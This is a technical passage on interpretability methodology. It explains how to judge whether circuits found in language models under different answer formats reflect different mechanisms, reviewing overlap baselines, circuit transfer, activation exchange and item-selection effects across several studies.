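Circuits found with two answer formats nearly always differ. This suggests different mechanisms only if the circuits differ more than two circuits found with the same format do, and if they also behave differently when tested.

### How much circuits differ within one format

Wu and colleagues use the term resampling variance for changes in a circuit that come only from a new sample of prompts. To measure it, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, searched for a circuit on each, and compared all six pairs of circuits. They did this for two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, on subject–verb agreement, name completion and a task in which the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1332 to the year 13" with a number above 32.

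Some of this variance comes from the way attribution patching scores edges. The version with averaged gradients multiplies the total change in an activation by the average slope, which is inaccurate if the activation changes unevenly. Suppose the input moves from the counterfactual to the clean prompt in two steps. In the first step, an activation rises by 1 and the slope is 2. In the second, it rises by 9 and the slope is 0. Its real contribution is 2, but the averaged method multiplies a total rise of 10 by an average slope of 1 and gets 10. Wu and colleagues multiply the slope and the change within each step k instead:

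$$\text{score} = \sum_k \text{slope}_k \,(a_{k+1} - a_k)$$

Circuits found with CEAP overlapped across samples at least as much as those found with averaged gradients, and often more. But they weren't consistently more faithful, so a circuit can become more reproducible without describing the model more accurately.

### Reading an overlap of 0.33

To see how to take this variance into account, suppose the cloze circuit and the multiple-choice circuit for a task have 200 edges each and share 100, which gives an overlap index of 100/300, or 0.33. Whether this is low depends on how it compares with two other numbers.

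The ceiling is the overlap that two circuits reach when the format stays the same. To measure it, the experimenter splits the cloze prompts into halves and searches for a 200-edge circuit on each. If these circuits share 158 edges out of 242 distinct ones, the overlap index is 158/242, or 0.65. So 42 of the 200 edges in each circuit differ even though the format is the same.

The other is the chance level. If the model has 3,400 edges, two random sets of 200 share about 12 of them (200 × 200/3,400), for an index of 12/388, or 0.03. On a scale from chance to ceiling, the two formats reach

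$$\frac{0.33 - 0.03}{0.65 - 0.03} = 0.48$$

The two formats overlap about half as much as we would expect if format made no difference. But if the two halves of the data had shared only 104 edges, the ceiling would be 0.35 and the formats would reach 94% of it, leaving almost no format effect to explain. Both cases are realistic, since Feldhus and colleagues found an overlap of 0.76 in one model and 0.35 in another when they split their data on grammaticality judgements.

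Both reference points, the ceiling and the chance level, can be too low. A circuit found on half the prompts is noisier than one found on all of them, which lowers the ceiling. Finding the cloze circuit on one half of the questions and the multiple-choice circuit on the other half avoids this problem. The chance level is too low if some edges score highly on almost any task. In GPT-2 Small, circuits for unrelated tasks often had an edge overlap between 0.05 and 0.15. Using 0.10 as the lower reference point reduces the result in the example from 0.48 to 0.42.

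Changing the format also changes the wording, so it is also useful to compare against a reworded prompt in the old format. If rewording the cloze prompt alone reduced the overlap to 0.40, most of the drop from 0.65 to 0.33 could come from wording. This is plausible, since Feldhus and colleagues found overlaps as low as 0.42 when they tried stronger rewordings within the rating format.

### When the sentence pattern changes

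Wu and colleagues call the effect of wording "rephrasing variance". They searched for a separate agreement circuit in GPT-2 Small for each of 1,000 prompts, which were built on 15 sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version. Circuits within each of their two groups overlapped substantially, but the groups had almost no edges in common.

They also found that circuits in Pythia-160M and circuits for name completion depended on the template. The evidence for name completion in GPT-2 Small is weaker, because even circuits with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's total, did not reach the faithfulness target.

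The researchers conclude that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Under that definition, a question asked in two formats would be two tasks whenever the circuits differed, so one could no longer ask whether the format had changed how the model does the task.

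The circuits for all 15 patterns fell into two groups, so a few circuits might cover most of the ways to phrase the task, even though the number of possible templates is unlimited.

The patterns also differ in grammar. After "The teacher next to the parents", the verb has to agree with "teacher", so attention has to bring that noun's number to the last position. After "The teachers the parent", the next verb has to agree with "parent", which is the last word, so the number is already there. The counterfactual prompts change the first noun in the first pattern and the last noun in the second. If the two groups follow this division, the model may really use two mechanisms, but the reason would be that the sentences have different grammar, not that they express the same thing in different words.

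Wu and colleagues took one pair of prompts and ran each prompt's circuit on the other prompt. The two circuits had 712 and 754 edges and an overlap of only 0.126. The table shows the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.353 | 0.336 | 0.257 |
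| The teachers the parent | 0.120 | 0.072 | −0.224 |

The researchers emphasize the last value and say the borrowed circuit pushed the model in the opposite direction. But a circuit that did nothing would probably also get a negative score, because every edge outside the circuit carries activations from the counterfactual prompt, for which the other verb form is right. Distinguishing these two possibilities would require the model's score on the counterfactual prompt, which the researchers don't report.

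In the other direction, the transferred circuit still clearly favoured the correct form. Transfer therefore worked in only one direction, even though the overlap was the same low value in both.

### Different circuits that do the same work

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the template fixed and changed only how common its words were. Their main task was copying. Given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", where each letter stands for an unrelated word, the model has to continue with "D". The words came from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to very common, or from a mixture of all four. The researchers drew three samples for each of these five conditions and used each sample to search for a circuit in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. They searched with ACDC, which goes through a model's edges one at a time and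 removes those that hardly affect its output.

The table shows the average overlap between circuits. The last column gives the overlap expected for random sets of edges, which is about p/(2 − p) if each set contains a share p of all edges.

| Model | Same frequency band | Different bands | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.07 |
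| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.01 |

In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency bands overlap by 0.366, and two circuits for the same band overlap by only 0.385. The differences between bands are statistically reliable but very small, so the low overlap is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

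#### Running the circuits on other words

Circuits also worked on words from other frequency bands, but those for rarer words transferred better. In Pythia-410M, circuits for rarer words copied 96.5% of common words correctly, and circuits for common words copied 91.7% of rarer ones. In Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 92.1% and 71.7%. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words.

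A common core made up only of edges found in all five conditions recovered 71% of a full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding edges found in three or four of the conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The core that works therefore includes edges that are missing from one or two of the five circuits. This is the expected result if the model has several usable routes and the search keeps different ones each time.

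In another test, the researchers started with the edges common to all five conditions and added others from one band's circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. The added edges seem to include some that several bands share, although the researchers describe them as specific to one band, because the gains match the whole difference between the common edges and a full circuit. The test supports the claim that whole circuits are interchangeable, but it is weaker evidence about edges that occur in only one band. Those edges are probably mostly noise, since 87–93% of them appeared in only one of the three samples.

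#### Exchanging internal states

Bayat Makou and colleagues also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt with words from one band into a prompt with words from another. The four larger models then produced the first prompt's word at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

This is weaker evidence for a common mechanism than it seems. The exchange worked best at layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M and layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. At that depth, the activation probably already represents the word the model is about to produce, so the exchange could succeed even if the model had found the word in two different ways.

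#### A case with two real mechanisms

To check that their tests can detect a real difference, the researchers trained small four-layer transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorized table, depending on the first token. In six models, zeroing the attention heads above the first layer impaired only copying, and zeroing the MLP layers there impaired only the memorized answers.

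Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and circuits for different rules by 0.211, compared with 0.141 by chance. A circuit was almost always right on its own rule but only 58% of the time on the other, not much better than guessing between the two rules' answers.

On a scale from chance to ceiling, the overlap between the two rules, which are two real mechanisms, is 0.11, while the overlap between frequency bands in Pythia-1.4B is 0.95. Without these reference points, the raw overlaps of 0.211 and 0.366 don't look very different.

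This experiment is the most similar in the study to a change of answer format, because one token determines what kind of answer the model must give to an otherwise identical prompt. But the models were tiny, and the researchers designed the task to require two mechanisms.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The two studies' measurements are compatible. Both include subject–verb agreement in Pythia-160M, but Bayat Makou and colleagues used a single sentence pattern, in which another noun separates the subject from the verb. Their circuits overlapped by 0.69 between bands and 0.71 within a band, and the edges outside the common core helped almost equally in all bands. Wu and colleagues varied the sentence pattern. A model could use one mechanism for rare and common words and still need a different one when the subject is next to the verb.

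Researchers disagree about what a difference between circuits means. Wu and colleagues interpret different circuits as evidence of redundant algorithms for one task. The copying results show that low edge overlap alone doesn't establish this, but they don't rule it out for the agreement circuits, whose overlap was close to zero. Settling that would require running circuits from each group on many prompts from the other, and Wu and colleagues report only one such pair.

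The circuits also come from different amounts of data. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched on about 1,000 prompts at a time, while each circuit in the two agreement groups comes from a single prompt. A circuit for one prompt can include edges that matter only for that prompt's wording. This could lower the overlap between any two such circuits, but it doesn't explain why they form two groups.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested something closer to a change of template by removing the ten unrelated words between the two copies of the sequence, which shortened the prompt from 21 tokens to 11. In Pythia-160M, the circuits for the long and short prompts had an overlap of 0.54, but each worked almost as well on the other prompt as on its own. A new template therefore doesn't always involve a new mechanism.

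Switching from a cloze prompt to a multiple-choice prompt adds text and moves the decisive information, so it is more like changing the sentence pattern than changing word frequency. Low overlap between the components found in the two formats is therefore expected, and determining whether the mechanism differs requires other tests.

### Stronger and weaker tests

The table ranks four tests by how directly they address whether two formats share a mechanism, starting with the weakest.

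| Test | What a positive result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Edge overlap | The searches kept the same connections | Sampling and redundant routes lower it |
| Component overlap | Both formats use the same heads and MLP layers | The components may do different work |
| Running one format's circuit on the other | The same connections are sufficient in both formats | The circuit may lack only the other format's output stage |
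| Exchanging activations between formats | One format can use what the model computed in the other | A late exchange may transfer only the output token |

#### Why overlap misleads

Hanna and colleagues compared automatically found circuits with circuits found by hand. For name completion in GPT-2 Small, they took the smallest circuit from basic attribution patching that contained at least 90% of the components in the manual circuit. It recovered 0% of the behaviour, while a circuit chosen the same way for continuing a year recovered 51%. A search can thus find nearly all the right components and still miss a component or connection that the others depend on.

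Edge overlap can mislead in the same way. For subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues used the circuit found by activation patching as a reference. At about 250 edges, the circuit from basic attribution patching shared more edges with the reference circuit than the circuit from the version with averaged gradients did. But the basic version's circuit performed poorly, while the other two performed well.

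Shared components can also do different things. Franco and colleagues (2026), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that a head in the name-completion circuit kept its general role across templates but carried different internal signals. Even the general role may change between answer formats.

#### Running one format's circuit on the other

This test is informative only if the circuit works in its own format. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their search using attribution patching with averaged gradients. In the four larger models, the new circuits were only 2–15% accurate on their own frequency band, compared with 88–96% for ACDC circuits of the same size. If a circuit that weak failed in another format, one could not attribute the failure to the format.

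The result also depends on which connections the experimenter leaves intact. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the search selected any of them. Compared with keeping only the selected connections, this raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. Tested this way, a cloze circuit might seem to work on multiple-choice prompts because of connections that the search never selected.

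If a circuit found on cloze prompts fails on a multiple-choice prompt, the failure is hard to interpret. The circuit lacks the components that link options to letters, so it would fail no matter what else the two formats share. A fairer test would add the components found by swapping labels on the multiple-choice prompt, then check whether the combined circuit picks the right letter.

#### Exchanging activations

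Swapping activations between formats can address this problem, because the model still uses the receiving format's output stage. Suppose inserting the state from a cloze prompt whose answer is 38 makes the model pick the letter for 38 on a multiple-choice prompt, and inserting the state for 41 makes it pick the letter for 41. Later components must then be able to use what the model computed on the cloze prompt.

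A failed exchange is weaker evidence than a successful one. Feldhus and colleagues reliably moved judgements from ratings into verdicts in only one of five models, and the failures could have come from the evaluator or the output stage.

The same computation could also happen at different depths in different formats, in which case an exchange between the same layers would combine different stages of it. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a difference in depth between rare and common words. When they converted the activations at each layer into predictions, the prediction settled at 78–90% of the model's depth for rare words and at 61–72% for common ones. Trying several pairs of layers would show whether a difference in depth is the reason an exchange failed.

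### Carrying a task from one wording to another

Research on function vectors provides many such exchanges, though between wordings rather than full answer formats. A function vector represents which task the model should do, such as naming a capital. Experimenters compute it by averaging the last token's activation over prompts with solved examples and subtracting the average over prompts without them. Adding the vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

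Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested whether a vector computed with one template works in another. The study covered 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight templates, including statements ("The capital of France is"), questions ("What is the capital of France?") and a code-like notation ("capital(France) ="). This made 4,032 combinations of source template, target template, task and model. The table shows accuracy for five of the tasks in the base Llama-3.1-8B model.

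| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite of a word | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Capital of a country | 66.5% | 63.2% |
| English to Spanish | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Past tense | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Plural | 84.5% | 88.7% |

Most tasks lost little. Nadaf attributes the larger drop for translation to a few source templates that produced weak vectors. Matching the templates' styles made no measurable difference. In this model, accuracy averaged 42.4% when both templates had the same style, such as two questions, and 43.8% when the styles differed.

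Like edge overlap, the similarity between two vectors was a poor substitute for testing what they do, because it hardly predicted whether one would work in place of the other. Once Nadaf took the task into account, the angle between the vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in accuracy.

The results probably overstate how much the vectors contribute. Every template names or describes the task, so a model can often answer without any vector. But in the templates they came from, the vectors raised average accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points over prompts without examples, depending on the model. Nadaf also reports accuracy for the layer and vector strength that worked best, which biases the scores upward.

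A successful transfer shows that the model can use the same signal for "name the capital" in a question and in a statement. The model may still use different heads and MLP layers to find the capital in each format, because those components act after the experimenter adds the vector.

None of the templates listed lettered options, so the study doesn't test transfer from cloze prompts to multiple-choice prompts. That transfer may be harder, because the steering directions that Gao and colleagues derived from lettered prompts mostly followed the letter rather than the meaning. One could test this by taking the vector for capitals from a cloze prompt and adding it to a prompt that lists a country's capital, currency and language as lettered options but doesn't say which to choose. If the model then picked the capital's letter, and picked its new letter after the options were reshuffled, the two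 formats would share at least the signal for the task.

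## Comparing results across studies

Many published comparisons between tasks also compare answer formats. A study might report that arithmetic and common sense depend on different components when its arithmetic questions required a written solution and its common-sense questions required a choice among four endings. Whether format could explain such a result depends on the study's prompts and scoring. Format could explain much of the result in the first of the three studies below and little of the result in the second. The third study's design can't separate format from task.

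### Which abilities survive the removal of components

Hybrid language models combine ordinary attention with a mechanism that needs less compute and keeps a running summary of the text. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, studied two small hybrids. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, 18 of the 24 layers use the summary mechanism and 6 use attention. Falcon-H1-0.5B has both side by side in each of its 36 blocks. The researchers switched off one mechanism throughout the model and measured percent accuracy on five benchmarks.

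| Benchmark | Qwen, intact | Without cheaper mechanism | Without attention | Falcon, intact | Without cheaper mechanism | Without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.9 | 25.0 | 21.4 | 56.8 | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 74.2 | 26.1 | 22.7 | 73.6 | 21.1 | 21.4 |
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 51.6 | 26.8 | 34.1 | 51.2 | 26.5 | 36.9 |
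| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 28.5 | 23.0 | 26.7 | 22.3 | 26.3 | 22.7 |

They conclude that mathematical reasoning is the most fragile ability, that common sense (HellaSwag) depends more on the lower-compute mechanism than on attention, and that factual discrimination (TruthfulQA) is the most robust.

Borobia and colleagues state how many solved examples each prompt contained, but not how they scored the answers. Models normally write out a solution to GSM8K problems. The other four benchmarks offer answer options, which an experimenter can score by letter or by the probability of each option's text. The explanation of the results that follows is therefore only a possible one.

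#### Mathematics and the zero score

Guessing gets about 25% of four-option questions right and almost no open maths problems, so a model that scores 25% on MMLU has lost its ability as completely as one that scores zero on GSM8K. Although the GSM8K score fell to zero, ARC-Challenge fell the most, by 48–53 percentage points compared with 35–40 for GSM8K.

Guessing also limits what the random controls can show. A model that guessed on every question would average about 20% across the five benchmarks. In the three cases with a control, average accuracy was 19.8–21.0% after removing a whole mechanism and 19.9–20.6% after removing the same number of random components. Both are close to chance, so average accuracy can't show whether the choice of components mattered.

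Milder damage is more informative. When the researchers removed attention from only the middle third of Falcon, ARC-Challenge fell to 55.5%. With chance at 25%, the share of above-chance accuracy that remained was

$$\frac{55.5 - 25}{73.6 - 25} = 0.63$$

The shares for MMLU and HellaSwag were similar (0.60 and 0.62), but the model solved none of 50 GSM8K problems. GSM8K was more fragile here, and Borobia and colleagues infer that attention in the middle layers is critical for mathematical reasoning.

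Answer length could have the same effect. Suppose the damaged model produces an acceptable token 97% of the time, and one bad token makes the whole answer wrong. It would get 97% of single-letter answers right, but only 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, of 100-token solutions. This exaggerates the effect, because real models sometimes recover from a bad step. A fairer test would swap the formats, presenting the maths problems with lettered options and no written steps, and the exam questions with written reasoning. If the damage then lowered exam scores more than maths scores, the format would be the cause.

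#### Common sense and the probability of a text

The HellaSwag comparison in Qwen is uneven because one condition removes 18 layers and the other removes 6, in both cases along with their MLPs. Falcon is a better test, since the researchers could switch off either mechanism in every block and leave the rest of the block intact. Its HellaSwag score still fell less without attention (to 36.9%) than without the mechanism that uses less compute (to 26.5%).

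If the researchers scored HellaSwag by the probability of each ending, a model would need to recognize plausible text, and Falcon could still do this fairly well without attention. Removing attention raised its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, from 5.6 to 17.7, while removing the mechanism that uses less compute raised it to 295. Lettered questions also require symbol binding, or linking each answer to its letter, for which ordinary transformers use attention heads. If hybrids do the same, removing attention should reduce accuracy on lettered questions to chance, as happened with MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

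The asymmetry could thus come from a difference in scoring method rather than a difference between common sense and knowledge. Scoring HellaSwag both ways would settle this.

#### A score with no room to fall

The intact models scored 28.5% and 22.3% on TruthfulQA, close to what guessing would achieve. They had hardly any ability to lose, so the benchmark's robustness needs no explanation in terms of components. Falcon's score rose to 26.3% without the mechanism that uses less compute. Borobia and colleagues suggest that the damaged model was less confident in misleading answers. This is possible because a model that prefers common misconceptions can do worse than chance and improve by guessing, but the higher score wouldn't show that the model could still recognize true statements.

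### Grammar and reasoning in the same format

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) asked whether models use different components for formal tasks, such as grammar and word meaning, and functional tasks, such as reasoning and recalling facts. They searched for circuits in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The last column shows whether they measured a difference between probabilities or between logits.

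| Group | Task | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet → are | Probability |
| Formal | Gendered pronouns | Maria said that → she | Logit |
| Formal | "Never" or "ever" | The customer that the managers liked has → never | Logit |
| Formal | Categories | Roses are a type of → flower | Probability |
| Formal | Invented plurals | First, there was one trult. Now there are two → trults | Probability |
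| Functional | Name completion | Then Alice gave a bottle of water to → Bob | Logit |
| Functional | Tracking objects | Box F contains the → apple | Logit |
| Functional | Object colours | What color is the textbook? → orange | Logit |
| Functional | Later year | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18 → 43 or higher | Probability |
| Functional | Capitals | France, whose capital, → Paris | Logit |

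Nine tasks are text completions, one is a question with a one-word answer, and none is multiple choice. Answer format is therefore nearly the same across the groups and can't explain a difference between them.

The researchers found that edge overlap was similar within and across the two groups of tasks. The median was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. The groups separated more clearly when the researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks. Median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 or 0.05 across groups, depending on which group the circuit came from. In the preprint, the researchers concluded that formal tasks may share mechanisms. In the journal version (2026), they are more confident of this, but add that not every formal task needs all of these mechanisms.

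The measures are less balanced than the formats, because three formal tasks but only one functional task use probabilities. If tasks looked similar only because they shared a measure, functional pairs should be the most similar, since six of the ten share one. Formal pairs should be no more similar than mixed pairs, since four of ten formal pairs and 11 of 25 mixed pairs share a measure. But formal circuits worked better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, so a shared measure doesn't explain that result. Measuring logit differences for every task would test this more directly.

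In name completion, object tracking and object colours, the model can copy the answer from the prompt. Circuits for these three tasks overlapped by 0.27 on average, well above the usual 0.11. Hanna and colleagues suggest that the overlap is higher because all three tasks require the model to keep track of a situation, but copying could also explain it. A tracking task whose answer doesn't appear in the prompt would help separate the two explanations.

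They also found that every MLP layer was in every task's circuit. So if two other studies list the same MLP layer, that overlap is weak evidence of a common mechanism, even if their answer formats match.

### A benchmark with one format per task

Mueller and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with different answer formats for their benchmark, MIB. The table shows what else changes with the format.

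| Task | Prompt | Answer | Training examples | Change in the counterfactual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | Sentence | Name | 10,000 | A third name replaces the repeated one |
| Arithmetic | Question, sentence or equation | Number | 34,400 (addition), 17,400 (subtraction) | Different numbers |
| Object colours | Lettered options | Letter | 110 | Different letters or order |
| ARC | Lettered options | Letter | 2,251 (easy), 1,119 (challenge) | Different letters or order |

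This is fine for the benchmark's main purpose, which is to compare localization methods on the same task. Comparing scores between tasks is riskier. In Llama-3.1 8B, attribution patching with averaged gradients found circuits whose deviation from the full model (0 is best) was 0.01 on names and 0.00 on arithmetic, but 0.14 on colours and 0.11–0.22 on ARC. This gap may not mean that the components behind lettered answers are harder to localize. It largely disappears in Gemma-2 2B, where the deviations were 0.04 for names, 0.06 for colours and 0.04 for easy ARC questions. Even in Llama, the gap could come from the content, the counterfactual prompts or the small number of colour questions.

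Averages for whole models have the same problem. The reported circuit scores cover only the names task for GPT-2 Small, the names and colours tasks for Qwen-2.5, and all the tasks for Llama. Comparing GPT-2 Small's average with Llama's would therefore compare scores on completion with scores on a mixture of formats.

Other studies have the same mixture of answer formats. Arad and colleagues used the same tasks in their competition. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, took the name and colour prompts from MIB and added verb agreement. Their method runs two possible answers through the model without the prompt and looks for components whose outputs point in the direction that separates the two answers. Without the prompt, the word "Paris" still has a meaning, but the letter "D" isn't tied to any particular option. One would therefore expect the method to find components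 that recall or copy an answer on completion prompts, but mainly components that produce the letter on lettered prompts.

The missing combinations would be easy to add. The question "A box is brown. What color is a box?" still has the answer "brown" without its options, and one could add four options to the arithmetic questions. MIB already contains sums worded as questions, sentences and equations, so a separate circuit search for each wording would show how much wording matters when the answer is always a number.

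### How formats select different questions

Researchers usually localize a behaviour on questions that the model answers correctly. When Mueller and colleagues looked for variables such as the position of the correct option, they excluded every example in which the model got either the original or a counterfactual prompt wrong. This makes sense within one format, but if a model can answer a question in only one of two formats, localization studies of those formats will use different questions.

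In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots the same questions about current news, once with five options and once in free text. Five chatbots answered 150 questions each and one answered 100, for a total of 850 paired items. The chatbots got 86.9% right with options and 70.2–71.1% right in free text, depending on which of three language models graded the free-text answers.

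That is 739 correct answers out of 850 with options and about 600 without. Between 489 (739 + 600 − 850) and 600 items were therefore right in both formats. A filter for correct answers would keep between 139 and 250 items in the lettered version that it would exclude from the free-text version.

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of this. If a chatbot knows a share k of the answers and guesses among five options otherwise, then

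$$k + \frac{1-k}{5} = 0.869$$

which gives k = 0.836, still far above 0.71. The options may help a chatbot rule out wrong answers or choose better search terms, since all six could search the web. Suzgun and colleagues tested commercial products and not their internal components, so the figures only illustrate item selection. The ranking of the chatbots was the same in both formats, so a stable ranking doesn't mean that the models get the same questions right.

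Item selection can change a component's score even if the component does the same thing in both formats. Suppose a component that retrieves facts has a patching effect of 0.8 on questions the model can answer in free text, and 0 on those it can answer only with options. Its average effect on the free-text items is 0.8. If the model can answer 500 of the 739 lettered items in free text, the component's average effect on the lettered items is 0.8 × 500/739, or about 0.54, and a cut-off of 0.6 would exclude it from the lettered circuit.

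The difference between formats is larger when the model must answer both the original and the counterfactual prompt correctly. If success on the two prompts were independent, this filter would keep 76% (0.869²) of the pairs with options but only about 50% of the free-text pairs.

The simplest solution is to use only the questions that a model answers correctly in both formats. For lettered questions, it also helps to rotate the options and require the right answer in every rotation. A model that always picks "A" would be right in only one of four rotations and so would fail. However, the remaining questions are probably easier than average, and they exclude those on which format affects accuracy. The questions that the model answers correctly in only one format are therefore worth analysing separately.

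### Separating task from format

To separate the effects of task and format, a study needs to test each task in each format. For example, testing capitals and addition as both cloze and multiple-choice prompts gives four circuits, one for each combination. The overlaps in this table are invented.

| Circuits compared | Task | Format | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of the same prompts (average) | Same | Same | 0.65 |
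| Capitals, cloze / addition, cloze | Different | Same | 0.42 |
| Capitals, letters / addition, letters | Different | Same | 0.58 |
| Capitals, cloze / capitals, letters | Same | Different | 0.26 |
| Addition, cloze / addition, letters | Same | Different | 0.22 |
| Capitals, cloze / addition, letters | Different | Different | 0.20 |
| Capitals, letters / addition, cloze | Different | Different | 0.18 |

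An unbalanced study might compare only capitals on cloze prompts with addition on multiple-choice prompts. It would find an overlap of 0.20, far below the 0.65 overlap between two halves of the same prompt set, and might conclude that models recall facts and add numbers with largely separate components.

The full table shows that this would be wrong. The average overlap is 0.50 when only the task changes, 0.24 when only the format changes and 0.19 when both change. The size of each effect depends on what one changes first:

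- Changing the task lowers the overlap by 0.15 if the format stays the same (0.65 to 0.50) and by 0.05 if the format has already changed (0.24 to 0.19). The average is 0.10.
- Changing the format lowers it by 0.41 if the task stays the same (0.65 to 0.24) and by 0.31 if the task has already changed (0.50 to 0.19). The average is 0.36.

Together these make up the total drop of 0.46, and format accounts for most of it. If the averages of 0.50 and 0.24 were swapped, the task would account for most of it instead, but the unbalanced study would still find 0.20, so it can't distinguish between the two cases.

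The components for capitals and addition overlap more on lettered questions (0.58) than on cloze prompts (0.42), plausibly because answering any lettered question requires components that retrieve a label. A study that used only lettered questions would therefore underestimate how much the components for the two tasks differ.

Hanna and colleagues compared different tasks in nearly the same format. MIB allows that comparison and one in which both task and format change, but it has no task in two formats. The drop from the first comparison to the second would therefore include both the effect of format and any extra difference between the tasks in the second.

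The same design works with other measures, such as how well a circuit found on one task recovers the model's behaviour on another. Each combination should include several wordings.

### What a study needs to report

Two of the studies above used almost the same question, about the colour of an object, to look for circuits in Gemma-2 2B. Hanna and colleagues expected a word as the answer, while Mueller and colleagues expected a letter. Any difference between the circuits is not necessarily due to the format.

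The first study's prompt describes several objects, while the second study's describes only one. The first study's counterfactual prompt changes the colours and the object in question, while the second's changes the letters or their order. Readers can spot these problems only because both studies describe their prompts and measurements. The table lists the information needed to compare results across formats and the error that each item helps prevent.

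| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The complete prompt, including solved examples and its last words | Attributing a difference in wording to the task or format |
| How the answer was scored: generated text, probability of each candidate, or letter | Mistaking a difference in scoring for a difference in ability |
| The intact model's score, the chance level and the result of removing random components | Calling an ability robust when its score had no room to fall |
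| What the counterfactual prompt changes and what it leaves the same | Concluding that a component is unimportant when its output was the same in both runs |
| The tokens compared, and whether the measure uses logits or probabilities | Missing components that lower the right answer's score, or that favour the format as a whole |
| The positions patched | Concluding that a model does no work on the options before the last token |
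| Accuracy in each format, and which questions the study kept | Attributing a difference between questions to the components |
| The overlap between circuits from separate samples in the same format | Mistaking sampling noise for an effect of format |
| For written reasoning, where the text states the answer and whether the model continues after the patch | Mistaking components that copy a result for those that compute it |
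| The scores of all components, including those below the cut-off | Treating a component just above the cut-off in one format and just below it in the other as specific to one format |
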